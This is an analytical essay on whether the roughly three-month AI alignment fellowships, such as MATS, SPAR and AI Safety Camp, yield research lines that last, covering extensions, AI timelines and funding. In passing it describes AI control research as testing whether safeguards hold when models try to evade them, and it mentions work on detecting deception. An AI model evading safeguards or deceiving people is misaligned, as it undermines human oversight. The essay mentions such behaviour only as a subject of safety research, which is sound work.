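# Short alignment fellowships and whether their research lines last

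## Fellowships, projects and research lines

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and how to notice when they do not. Much of it is experimental. Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network to learn how it produces an answer, while AI control researchers test whether safeguards still work when a model tries to get around them. Alignment is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also covers policy, security and the misuse of AI in biology.

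Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a fixed-term programme that gives newcomers a mentor, a research project, and a stipend or other support. Most fellowships last about three months, whereas a doctorate takes several years. Critics say that the short format, combined with the belief, common in AI safety, that advanced AI may arrive soon, leads people to start many projects but pursue few long enough to explore them in depth.

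### From application to final talk

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs its fellowships mainly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. MATS counted 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025, and its *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The ratio has therefore risen from about one mentor for every four fellows to nearly one for each fellow. This probably means that fellows work on more separate questions at a time, although several mentors often share a project. MATS also has three cohorts in 2026, in winter, summer and autumn. It describes the autumn cohort, which runs from 28 September to 4 December, as part of a shift to three fellowships a year.

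Applications for the winter 2027 cohort of MATS closed on 6 September 2026. Applicants first submit a general application, which consists of their background, two answers of 200 to 600 words, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass and want to do experimental work then take one or two further tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Applicants next choose among streams, which are research agendas under one or more mentors. Each stream belongs to one of seven broad tracks, such as Theory or Policy and Governance. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and then rank them. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to decide offers. MATS sends offers in November, and the 12-week programme starts on 19 January, 19 weeks after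 the application deadline.

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week, including at least an hour with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and get unstuck. MATS pays a stipend of $1,600 a week and also covers housing, travel and weekday meals. Halfway through, fellows submit a research plan. At the end they present their work at a symposium, which in summer 2025 included ten spotlight talks and a poster session with every project. Selected fellows can then continue for another six to twelve months with funding.

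Streams differ in how much say fellows have over their research question. The mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. Anthropic's researchers begin by pitching projects to fellows, who try some out for about a week and in week two join one under the researcher who pitched it. In an agent foundations stream on when people can justifiably trust an AI system, the mentor and fellow aim to settle on a topic by week two. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives fellows wide latitude to pick a project, subject to the mentor's agreement. Work on a mentor's question can continue after the fellow leaves, whereas a question the fellow came up with is more likely to be dropped unless the fellow keeps working on it.

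### Other programmes

Several other programmes last about as long but have very different hours. AI Safety Camp runs online, with teams that form around projects the organisers have already accepted. Its *11th edition* set ten hours a week for every collaborator. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is also remote and part-time, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Mentors and mentees may continue afterwards, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings in about 20 researchers at a time from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy.

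GovAI works on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should oversee AI. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lets fellows choose their topic after two weeks of exploring the field. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows work on projects that GovAI or its partners pitch. LASR Labs, in London, puts people into teams of three or four to write a paper. The AI company Anthropic launched its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, who started in March 2025.

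| Programme | Length | Hours a week | What comes at the end or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks (autumn 2026); 12 weeks (winter 2027) | 40 | Symposium; funded extension of 6 or 12 months for selected fellows |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | 10 | Encouragement to keep going as a team (2024 edition) |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 | Online Demo Day; optional continuation |
| PIBBSS | about 3 months | full-time | Symposium; no extension advertised |
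| GovAI research track | 3 months | full-time | Report, article or blog post; advice on the next job |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | full-time | An academic-style paper, written and submitted |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 6 months (2025 pilot) | 40 | A first-authored or co-first-authored paper, as the aim |

ERA's Cambridge fellowship (ten weeks) and IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* (three months full-time) fall in the same range. But weeks are a poor measure of effort. At five hours a week, SPAR's three months come to about 65 hours, while twelve weeks at MATS come to 480. A LASR team of four working 40-hour weeks puts in about 2,000 hours in total, and a single fellow in Anthropic's pilot had over 1,000.

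### People and research lines

A project is the piece of work a fellow takes on within one programme. The project cycle is the time from when the fellow starts on the question to the final talk or write-up, usually a few weeks to a few months. A research line lasts longer than a project. It is a series of studies on one question or method in which later work builds on earlier results, whoever does it.

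A project can open a research line, extend an existing one or stand alone. Two projects from the latest AI Safety Camp are examples of extending a line. Matt Farr's team set out to develop one section of an earlier position paper, on the risk that AI systems move to architectures that people find harder to interpret. Farr had already presented that paper at several venues. Ihor Kendiukhov proposed to try a method that other people had published for evaluating AI control with new arrangements of trusted and untrusted models.

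After a fellowship, the fellow's career and the research can each go well or badly, independently of the other. An alumnus stays in the field if they still work on AI safety, on any question. Line continuation means that someone, whether the fellow, the mentor or a stranger, takes the question or method further afterwards. Programmes mostly advertise figures on people and papers. MATS, for instance, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, but that figure would be the same if all of them had dropped their original questions.

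Suppose a fellow spends twelve weeks on a way to detect deception in language models and then takes a job at an AI laboratory, working on defences against misuse. She has stayed in the field, but her research line has lapsed unless her old mentor or somebody else builds on the result. Her CV would not show whether anyone has, so one would have to look for later papers that use her findings.

When a mentor gives the same question to the next cohort, it is harder to tell whether the research line has continued. If the new fellow starts from the earlier fellow's code and results, the line continues, even if the earlier fellow has since left AI safety. If the new fellow starts afresh, perhaps because the earlier fellow never wrote anything up, it does not. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which has happened. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations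 of how neural networks behave, advertised the same research direction in nearly the same words for the summer and autumn 2026 cohorts of MATS, and so did the mentors of the cybersecurity benchmarks. This is good evidence that these mentors kept to their agenda, but weak evidence that the autumn fellows are building on what the summer fellows found. The same caution applies to AI Safety Camp's funding request for its 12th edition, which mentions research agendas that the camp has hosted repeatedly.

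Fellows who use their project to get into a PhD program usually continue that line of research there. Some write their thesis about something else, and if the new subject is within AI safety, they remain in the field even though they have stopped working on the original line.

Continuation is also a matter of degree. The definition covers everything from one follow-up workshop paper to a decade of work. Critics who complain of shallow research mean something closer to the decade, so the number of lines with any follow-up is an upper bound on the number pursued in depth.

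### The argument in five premises

The case against short fellowships comes to this:

1. A few months admit only questions that a fellow can answer in that time.
2. Urgency favours quick results over continuing earlier work.
3. What comes after the fellowship rewards new finished pieces.
4. Most research lines begun in fellowships therefore lapse.
5. This is a loss, and not sound selection among ideas.

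The conclusion is that the field gets less deep research from its fellows than the same people and money could yield.

The programmes' own statements give some support to the premise about questions. AI Safety Camp asks prospective project leads whether a remote team could do the project in three months, and suggests that those with very ambitious plans choose a smaller sub-goal. When MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers in August 2026, it wrote that foundational problems often take years of concentrated effort. If so, a fellow with twelve weeks will tend to avoid such problems or take on a small piece of one. That piece might still be the first step in a long research line, so the premise doesn't show that lines lapse unless it is combined with the next two premises, which concern what the fellow does after that first step.

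Urgency framing is the view that advanced AI may arrive soon, so research should produce useful results soon. It rests on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. MATS calls the reduction of risks from powerful AI "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". In the description of his MATS stream, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda starts with the gaps between where the field is now and where researchers want it to be by the time of AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability), then focuses on the problems that can be usefully studied on today's models. The argument against fellowships holds only if such reasoning also makes people drop a research line after its first result. A researcher who expects advanced AI soon might equally conclude that there is no time to change subjects.

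The premise about rewards concerns employers, funders and admissions committees as much as the fellowships. LASR Labs builds its thirteen weeks around getting a paper submitted, and SPAR tells applicants that the work they produce will serve as a strong signal for future opportunities. These facts don't establish the critics' argument, because a follow-up study is also a finished piece of work. The critics need to show that a second paper on the old question helps a young researcher's career less than a first paper on a new one, or that it takes so much longer that nobody can wait for it.

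Tracing projects can show whether most research lines lapse, even without knowing why anyone stopped. All the suggested causes might be present and most lines might still survive because mentors carry them on. Most lines might also lapse for unrelated reasons, such as the idea failing or the fellow leaving research. Any count also needs a definition of a research line. A fellow who spends ten weeks on one experiment in a mentor's five-year programme has not started a new line, and including such projects will make the survival rate look higher than it is for the lines critics have in mind.

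The last premise is a value judgement and the hardest to test. The unfinished work would look the same whether a field had tried many ideas and dropped the bad ones or had abandoned good ones. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how promising the lapsed lines were when people left them, and what those people did instead. A comparison with ordinary academic research would also help, since many lines lapse in universities too.

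## What ten to twelve weeks allow, and what an extension adds

The critics' first premise is that fellows with only a few months can take on only questions they can answer in that time. How much this rules out depends on how many weeks are left for experiments after a fellow has learned the area and set aside time for writing up, and on whether the work has to stop when the programme ends.

### Where the weeks go

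A fellow who is new to a subfield has to learn it first. In interpretability, for example, this means reading the main papers and getting used to the software for looking inside a model. She also has to settle on a question, which can take time even when a mentor supplies most of it. In MATS's summer 2023 cohort, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the other half were somewhere in between.

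The experiments follow, usually in rounds. The fellow writes code, runs it, studies the results and decides what to try next. They spend the last weeks on the talk and the write-up.

The budget below is illustrative and uses assumed durations: three weeks for orientation (learning the area and choosing a question), two weeks for each round of experiments, and two weeks for writing. Extensions have no new orientation and four weeks for writing, because the aim is usually a full paper.

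| Period | Total weeks | Orientation | Writing | Left for experiments | Full rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Four-month extension | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Six-month extension | 26 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Twelve-month extension | 52 | 0 | 4 | 48 | 24 |

Three rounds are enough to get a result but leave little time to deal with surprises. A fellow might want to detect deception in language models, for example. In the first round she gets a published detector to work on her model. In the second she changes it and it seems to do better. In the third she checks whether it is picking up deception or something that tends to come with it, such as longer answers. If it is picking up length, she has learned something useful, but the programme ends before she can try a second design. With eleven more rounds she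 could build that design, test it on other models and look into anything odd she found.

The numbers change a lot with the assumed length of a round, and some research doesn't come in rounds at all. A fellow working on a mathematical proof might spend seven weeks stuck and then finish in two days. But in most experimental work, each round depends on the one before, so the length of the fellowship limits how far a fellow can follow a question.

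This is also why adding people helps less than one might expect. A team of four at LASR Labs can run four experiments at once, but in thirteen weeks it can't complete many more successive rounds than one person could. Part-time programmes are limited instead by working hours. A two-week round takes 80 hours at full-time pace, but the shortest commitment at SPAR totals about 65 hours.

Computing power seems to matter less than time. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that MATS budgets $12,000 of computing for each fellow and that most spend far less.

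A short programme has more time for research if orientation happens before it starts. In the winter of 2023–24, trainees in Neel Nanda's interpretability stream spent about a month learning remotely. They read papers, watched Nanda do research live, and ended with a research sprint in pairs. Ten of the 30 trainees went on to the ten-week programme in Berkeley, where the pairs continued their sprint projects, so they arrived with a question and some early results. In the illustrative budget, moving the three weeks of orientation to before the ten-week programme leaves eight weeks for experiments, enough for four rounds instead of two. The drawback is that 20 people spent a month on training without getting a place, although some past trainees said they had found it worthwhile anyway.

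Fellows in other streams had less of a head start that winter. MATS had replaced its usual training phase with seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, held during the programme. The median fellow attended four. One said as deadlines approached, it became much harder to spare about half a day for the reading and discussion. Fellows can also lose time repeating what others already know. MATS later found that some new fellows had been extending an earlier fellow's work without being in touch with that person, and estimated that an introduction could have saved them several weeks.

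Some direct evidence suggests that ten weeks fell short of what mentors hoped for. MATS asked the mentors of that winter cohort what they had expected to gain and what they had gained. The answers were close for most benefits, but far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed the gap to first-time mentors expecting more than ten weeks could deliver. This fits the critics' premise well, and it comes from people who had good reason to speak well of their own projects.

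*MATS alumni impact analysis* provides a second, weaker piece of evidence. It reports a survey of alumni of the first four MATS cohorts, which got 72 replies in early to mid 2024. One former machine learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer had they stayed in their job, because the technical problems there were harder and the work at MATS was faster paced and higher level. But that remark was about engineering skill, which research doesn't always need. Another alumnus praised the chance to focus only on work for two months, without having to think about food or logistics. Many doctoral students would welcome that, since they also have courses and teaching.

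### The research plan and the talk

In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows submitted a research plan halfway through the program. The plan had to describe a way AI could cause harm, explain how research could help prevent it, and set out a project with planned activities and outputs. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the description of the risk and up to 40 for each of the other two parts. The median score was 76 out of 100.

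Fellows gave ten-minute talks at the closing symposium. Other fellows, alumni, MATS staff and local researchers scored them out of 100, with 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. The average score was 86.

*MATS alumni impact analysis* quotes an alumnus of one of the first four cohorts who said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". Some mentors seem to have agreed. Rocket and colleagues wrote that in summer 2023, when the main research phase lasted only eight weeks, some mentors encouraged their fellows to put their research ahead of the plan. Some fellows neglected the plan for other reasons, such as not intending to apply for an extension.

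The time the assignments take is hard to estimate, because the complaint comes from one of 72 alumni and gives no number of hours. If the plan and the talk took a week between them, they would use up the one spare week in the twelve-week budget above and still leave time for all three rounds. They would also fit into the spare week of a ten-week programme, but any delay would then mean losing a round.

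Despite the complaint, the few days spent on the plan helped many fellows get about four more months. A plan for only the last five weeks of a ten-week programme would hardly be worth grading, but MATS used the grades to help decide who could continue afterwards. Many fellows also reused parts of their plan when they asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, to pay for the extension. The fund approved 30 of 42 such applications. For fellows who stopped after ten weeks, the plan was mostly practice in planning research, which was one of MATS's aims.

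After the winter programme, MATS also suggested that its fellows had been more deliberate about choosing publishable projects than the summer 2023 fellows, more of whom had changed direction repeatedly or done work they couldn't publish. This is only suggestive, because MATS inferred it from a survey question about career obstacles and from its own impressions, but it fits the critics' claim that fellows choose questions to suit the time they have. The change may also have been an improvement, since a fellow who changes direction three times in eight weeks is unlikely to study anything in depth.

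### The extension of 2024

The extension phase is the main answer to the complaint that the programme is too short. The best documented extension followed the winter 2023–24 cohort and ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Of that cohort's 63 fellows, 50 applied to continue and MATS accepted 36. It considered whether the mentor endorsed the fellow, whether the fellow had found independent funding, and how good the research plan was. The funding generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

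The four-month extension was much less structured than the main programme. Just under half of the fellows worked from a shared office in London, about as many worked remotely, and the rest stayed in Berkeley. Fellows met their mentors less often. Research managers partly made up for this with weekly meetings and help with papers, and fellows found the managers more useful than they had during the main programme.

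MATS received 16 replies to a survey near the end of the extension, mostly from people based in London, and surveyed and interviewed 18 people about five months after it ended. Almost all the fellows said they had wanted to continue because they were excited about their research. They felt that ten weeks had only been enough to build momentum and that they had been far from publishable results. They said they had used the main programme to get to know the field and begin a project, and the extension to finish the experiments and turn the results into papers. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work that outsiders could judge.

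About 75% of fellows published their results as a paper, a blog post or code. The share who published peer-reviewed work is less clear. According to the summary of MATS's findings, 57% of those who published got into a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. According to the main text, 57% of all fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. Either figure is good for people who had mostly been new to the field six months earlier, but the gap between them leaves it uncertain how often an extension ends in a finished study.

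Fellows had mixed feelings about what they had produced. A third had fallen short of their initial goals, a third had met them and a third had exceeded them. All of them worked full-time and nobody dropped out, so those who fell short had made a serious attempt. Some had trouble with motivation and productivity, and some felt isolated once they no longer had daily contact with the rest of the cohort.

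The career results were also mixed. About five months after the extension, 61% of respondents worked full-time on AI safety, 22% did some work related to it and 17% had no job. A third did independent research and 22% were doing a PhD. One had co-founded a research organisation, Decode Research. Most respondents had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and managed it. One respondent did join such a lab, in a technical role outside safety.

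The summary and the main text differ here too. The summary lists 6% of respondents (one of 18) at technical safety organisations, while the main text lists about 17% (three of 18) at established organisations. The two phrases may not cover the same employers, since an established organisation need not work on safety. The higher figure does make the categories add up to 18: six independent researchers, three people at organisations, four PhD students, one founder, one person learning new skills in industry and three people without work. Each respondent accounts for more than five percentage points.

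The most useful finding for the first premise is that 50 of 63 fellows applied to continue. Almost all of those who did continue were partway through something they cared about, having started on questions too big for the programme. If ten weeks admitted only questions that a fellow could answer in that time, most would have finished, and those who wanted more time would have wanted it for something new. So the premise is wrong if it means that short programmes keep people from starting on larger questions. A better version is that a few months are enough to start on such a question but rarely enough to settle it, and that what happens next depends on whether someone pays for the next few months.

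An extension can leave less time for new experiments than its length suggests. Fellows tended to plan around conference deadlines. The deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was on 22 May, just over seven weeks after the extension began, and the deadline for an interpretability workshop was a week later. A fellow who submitted to NeurIPS and set aside four weeks for writing had about three weeks of the extension for new experiments, enough for one full round. The extension continued for nine weeks after the NeurIPS deadline, but MATS didn't report how fellows used that time. It suggested fitting projects in later extensions more closely to conference deadlines. This would probably lead to more finished papers, but fellows might also stop investigating a result once they have enough for a submission.

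### What the extension itself caused

The way MATS chose fellows for the extension makes it impossible to attribute the 75% to the four extra months alone. Mentors had watched these fellows work for ten weeks before endorsing them. A mentor is more likely to endorse someone whose project is going well, and that person is more likely to publish with or without an extension. Funders and graders then selected again, partly for the same qualities.

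MATS gave no publication rate for the 14 applicants who didn't get in or the 13 fellows who never applied. Comparing them with the fellows who got an extension would be unfair to those without one, but it might also be unfair in the other direction, because some of the strongest fellows may leave for jobs. MATS suspected that more mentors had hired their fellows straight after the previous programme, and someone with a job offer has little reason to apply for an extension. Comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out would be more informative, as would choosing between borderline applicants by lottery. With around 50 applicants, a year or two of lotteries would still produce a small sample, but it would be better evidence than anything available from 2024.

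The results may also be skewed because only 18 of 36 people took part in the later survey and interviews, and people who are doing well are usually more willing to talk about it. MATS acknowledged this and said the answers matched what its staff had seen and heard informally.

The fellows' own comparison of the two phases avoids some of these problems because it concerns the same people. They were far from publishable results after ten weeks, and most had published something by the end of the year. This is fairly good evidence that they needed more time, but it doesn't show that they needed this programme, since some might have finished the same work in the first months of a PhD or in their evenings. People who have asked for more time and received it are also inclined to say they needed it.

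### Longer extensions since 2024

Extensions have become longer and more common. According to Rocket and colleagues, 33 of the 60 fellows in MATS's summer 2023 cohort applied for an extension of about 15 weeks after the eight-week research phase, and MATS accepted 25 of them, or 42% of the cohort. The share rose to 57% in 2024. In January 2026, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that about 75% of fellows continue for another six months, and in some cases for twelve. MATS's current offer, described in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, covers both lengths.

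In summer 2023, fellows had eight weeks plus a 42% chance of a 15-week extension, which averages roughly 14 weeks, not counting a month of remote training beforehand. Fellows now have twelve weeks plus a 75% chance of 26 more, which averages roughly 31 weeks. The critics' description of a project that lasts a few months was accurate for most MATS fellows three years ago, but now fits only about a quarter of them.

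PIBBSS advertises no extension, and SPAR and AI Safety Camp leave it to the mentor and the team to carry on. A critic could fairly say that MATS solved the problem of too little time for its own fellows by spending several times as much on each of them, and that most people who enter the field through a short project are not offered an extension.

A longer extension also doesn't guarantee deeper work. MATS does not appear to have described any later extension in as much detail as the 2024 one, so it is unclear what fellows do in months five to twelve. Kidd said that much of the great follow-up research happens in the extension. If he meant second studies that build on a first result, the extension is already producing short research lines. But in 2024 fellows mostly used it to finish their first study, which is not yet a research line. A fellow with time for eleven rounds of experiments might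 use six to complete a paper and five to follow up its most surprising result, or use all eleven to make one paper more convincing.

### Whether coding agents fit more into the same weeks

The two-week round in the budget is based on a person writing most of the code. By 2026, this work is often done by AI coding agents, programs that take an instruction, write and run code, and correct their own errors with little supervision. In the same interview with Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that using AI was now critical to succeeding in the field, and that such tools would lower the technical skill a person needs to contribute. He also thought that people would still have to check whether the output was good. If agents do the engineering, fellows may now be able to do in twelve weeks what used to take six months.

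Kirgis and colleagues tested how far agents can get without a researcher in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Most earlier tests gave agents narrow tasks with answers that a program can check, which leaves out open-ended research. Others sent AI-written papers to peer reviewers, whose judgements are often poor and partly random. Kirgis and colleagues instead chose two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. They gave agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress towards answering the questions.

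Two papers are a very small sample, and results from July 2026 may not hold for long because these systems improve quickly. The experiment also tested agents working alone, whereas a fellow would direct them. But it suggests that the building part of a project has become faster. Suppose a two-week round consists of six working days of building and four of studying the results and deciding what to do next. If agents cut the building to two days, a round takes six days, and the seven weeks left for experiments in a twelve-week programme hold five full rounds instead of three. If building took no time, they would hold eight. This is again an illustration, but it shows that even perfect coding agents would not turn twelve weeks into the equivalent of a six-month extension, because the fellow would still need time to study the results and plan the next round.

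Agents might also shorten the orientation, since a fellow can ask them to explain a paper or reproduce its main result. But choosing a good question seems close to what the agents in the experiment could not do, and it is a large part of what a fellow is there to learn. Rocket and colleagues reported that in summer 2023, mentors rated their fellows' research judgement at 7.1 out of 10 on average, where 7 meant that the fellow could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. If those ratings are accurate, many fellows could make good use of faster engineering. The mentors had different standards, though, and not all of them replied.

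Mentor time is another limit. MATS promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, and in the winter of 2023–24 the median fellow got two hours. A fellow working in two-week rounds can discuss each round before running the experiment and again after seeing the result, but six-day rounds allow barely one meeting each. A fellow with good judgement may not mind, but one who misreads a result just after a meeting could spend most of the next round on the mistake before the mentor hears about it.

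Coding agents probably let a fellow take a question further in the same twelve weeks, though not by as much as they speed up the coding. Fellows may not use the time that way, because the same tools also make it easier to start a second project. Someone who gets a first result in week six can either test it more thoroughly or move on.

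## How urgency affects the choice to continue

A fellow who thinks advanced AI is only a few years away has a reason to move on after a first result, because a long research line might not produce useful results in time. The critics' second premise is that this reasoning leads people to favour quick results over continuing earlier work.

In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the first general AI system for October 2032 and a weaker version for August 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave 2050 as the median year among experts, although it used a more demanding definition and assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100.

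Kidd told Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that he took about 2033 as the median date for AGI, with a 20% chance of it arriving by 2028. He would still give extra weight to the early scenarios, because they leave less time for research and policy and so may be more dangerous. A fellow who starts in January 2027 has time for a PhD if she plans for 2033, but for little more than the fellowship and its extension if she plans for 2028. Two people who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree about whether to pursue a long research line, because they may differ on which scenario they can do most about.

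### Mentors, fellows and funders

Timelines can affect a research line before it starts by shaping which questions mentors offer. Kidd said that most of the field's money and people go into the broad strategy of building AI systems that are safe enough to use and then having them do much of the remaining alignment research. A mentor who accepts this strategy has a reason to offer questions about monitoring and restraining current models. One who expected AGI in the 2060s might offer a question in mathematical theory instead. This changes which lines fellows begin, but it doesn't necessarily make them shorter. The AI Safety Camp project on control, for instance, was meant to extend an existing line.

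At the end of the programme, a fellow chooses between a second study of the same question and something new. Short timelines count against the second study only if its benefits come late. If she has a deception detector that works on one model, and another study could make it ready for use within a year, urgency is a reason to continue. Short timelines are a stronger argument against continuing with a theory that nobody could use for another four years.

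Funders have changed the most visibly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* said the 2026 total was on track to pass $1 billion, and gave shorter timelines as one of the main reasons. Its grantmakers now investigate proposals faster, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. One of its AI teams plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across timelines.

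A funder in a hurry can still pay for work that lasts. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. But these are established organisations, and a fellow with a half-finished project is in a different position. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how a grantmaking team gave more of its attention to creating new projects as its timelines shortened, because important gaps remained and nobody had sent good applications to fill them. This gives the critics some support, since it favours new projects. But the team also renews past grants and wants to expand its best grantees.

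Some long-range work also gets funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes the Agent Foundations Field Network. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, and few people expect it to produce usable safety techniques soon.

### The case for quick work

Research can help with a dangerous AI system only if people finish it in time to use it. If that system arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each contribution may matter more.

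Kidd's 2023 post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* gives newcomers a way to weigh this against slower plans. He had noticed many people come to believe in short timelines and drop everything for research that might help soon, although many of them lacked the skills to contribute much. He suggested that they write down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and then a plan for each year as if AGI were certain to arrive then. They should then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe, multiply that by the year's probability, and work towards the plan with the highest result (the "argmax").

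Suppose a newcomer gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, a 40% chance in 2032 and a 30% chance in 2042. She expects to contribute 2 units by starting safety research at once if it arrives in 2027, 4 by working in industry first if it arrives in 2032, and 6 by doing a PhD if it arrives in 2042. Weighted by probability, these contributions are 0.6, 1.6 and 1.8, so she should do the PhD. An experienced machine learning researcher with otherwise identical estimates might contribute 8 units in the 2027 scenario, which has a weighted value of 2.4, so this person should start at once.

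The exercise favours quick work mainly for people who can already do it well. Kidd also suggested blending the plans and warned people against adjusting their forecasts to justify a plan they already like.

Several commenters wanted newcomers to act sooner. One pointed out that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, and that being one researcher among 300 seems more useful than being one among 1,500. Another noted that people's forecasts kept moving earlier, so a plan should allow for them to move again. This commenter added that if everyone did a PhD, the community would produce less research in the meantime.

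Another commenter applied a rule from the mathematics of search, which is to explore for the first 1/e (about 37%) of the available time and then commit. This allows five to six years of exploring if AGI is 15 years away, but less than two if it is five years away. On this reasoning, short timelines are a reason to settle on a research line earlier, contrary to what the critics fear.

In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, Pauliina (2025) advised people with short timelines to stop putting most of their effort into applications. Pauliina had spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. Pauliina suggested they instead choose a risk, pick one to three promising ways to reduce it, find out who was already working on them, and offer those people specific help. The advice was only for people who had struggled to find a position, could motivate themselves and had enough savings.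 Even so, some commenters worried about people who couldn't afford unpaid work, and one warned that newcomers to lobbying could do harm without the right skills and contacts.

Someone who follows this advice joins a project that already exists, which could help it last. Another LessWrong user, plex, who contributed to the post, described handing over an organisation that runs AI safety websites to one of its volunteers. The volunteer then improved it more than plex thought he himself would have. An unfinished research line could pass to a new person in the same way, though plex's project was not research.

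Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, quantifies part of the argument. It compares how much good strategies would do (their leverage) if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because society would have longer to prepare for other problems. Work to prevent takeover in the 2027 scenario would therefore have to reduce the risk by 30–50% more than work for the 2035 scenario to do as much good.

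Forethought judged that experienced researchers who could start immediately might well manage this, but funders probably couldn't, because money takes time to spend well. Most fellows are new to the field, so Forethought's note gives them less reason to hurry than it gives their mentors. Forethought also points out that people would lose something by putting off all the work for later scenarios.

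### Nesov's reply

All of this assumes that a research line pays off only if people finish it. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputed that assumption in April 2025. His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do alignment research, either on their own or with people.
2. People can direct these systems towards research lines that already exist in a clear enough form. Without such lines, they must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
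3. The better people understand a line, the better they can direct AI to advance it, and the better they can judge whether it deserves the effort.
4. A few years of human work can improve that understanding, even if humans would need decades to finish.

An unfinished research line has value because future AI systems could be directed to complete it. Nesov thought this mattered most for agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control may be useful soon anyway. He also stressed that the argument holds even if AI takes over the research in a year or two.

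The least certain premise is that AI will be good enough at research before it is too late to use the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were not good enough, but they started with little more than a paper's central question, whereas Nesov had in mind a research line that people had already developed. To test directly whether partial work helps, researchers could give one set of agents only the question and another set the authors' half-finished notes.

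One could also argue that, since AI will do the research, people should leave it alone until then. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* lists a version of this as a bad argument, namely that resources should move away from today's work because later safety researchers will be much better placed. Nesov would answer that later researchers depend on the understanding earlier ones leave them.

A fellow's write-up matters more than it may seem in week twelve, because a research line that exists only in her head and some undocumented code is almost useless to anyone who takes it over. One commenter on Nesov's post thought the most useful things to hand over were a way to check whether an approach works and information about whether it can succeed. A careful account of a failed experiment could provide some of both.

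### Objections under the post

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would probably be better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he estimated that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-range research by "probably a factor of 10", because people could spend the same hours on the safety of existing systems or on governance. He doubted that agent foundations was heading in the right direction, and worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in later research. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested in long-range theory will want to believe it still matters.

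He gave no calculation for the factor of ten, and people who prefer quick projects have their own motives for believing in short timelines. But he is right that Nesov's argument doesn't show how large handover value is. It shows that short timelines don't reduce the value of long-range research to zero, which is a weaker claim than the one in Nesov's title.

Nikola Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems those leaders trusted, to decide which research lines AI systems would pursue. A line they didn't respect would probably not be pursued, so he suggested that researchers work on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also suggested leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

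John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that company leaders would matter little. He argued that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outside researchers can work on their own questions with a model near the frontier if any company sells access to one. He thought they should learn to use AI systems well as researchers instead of trying to win over executives.

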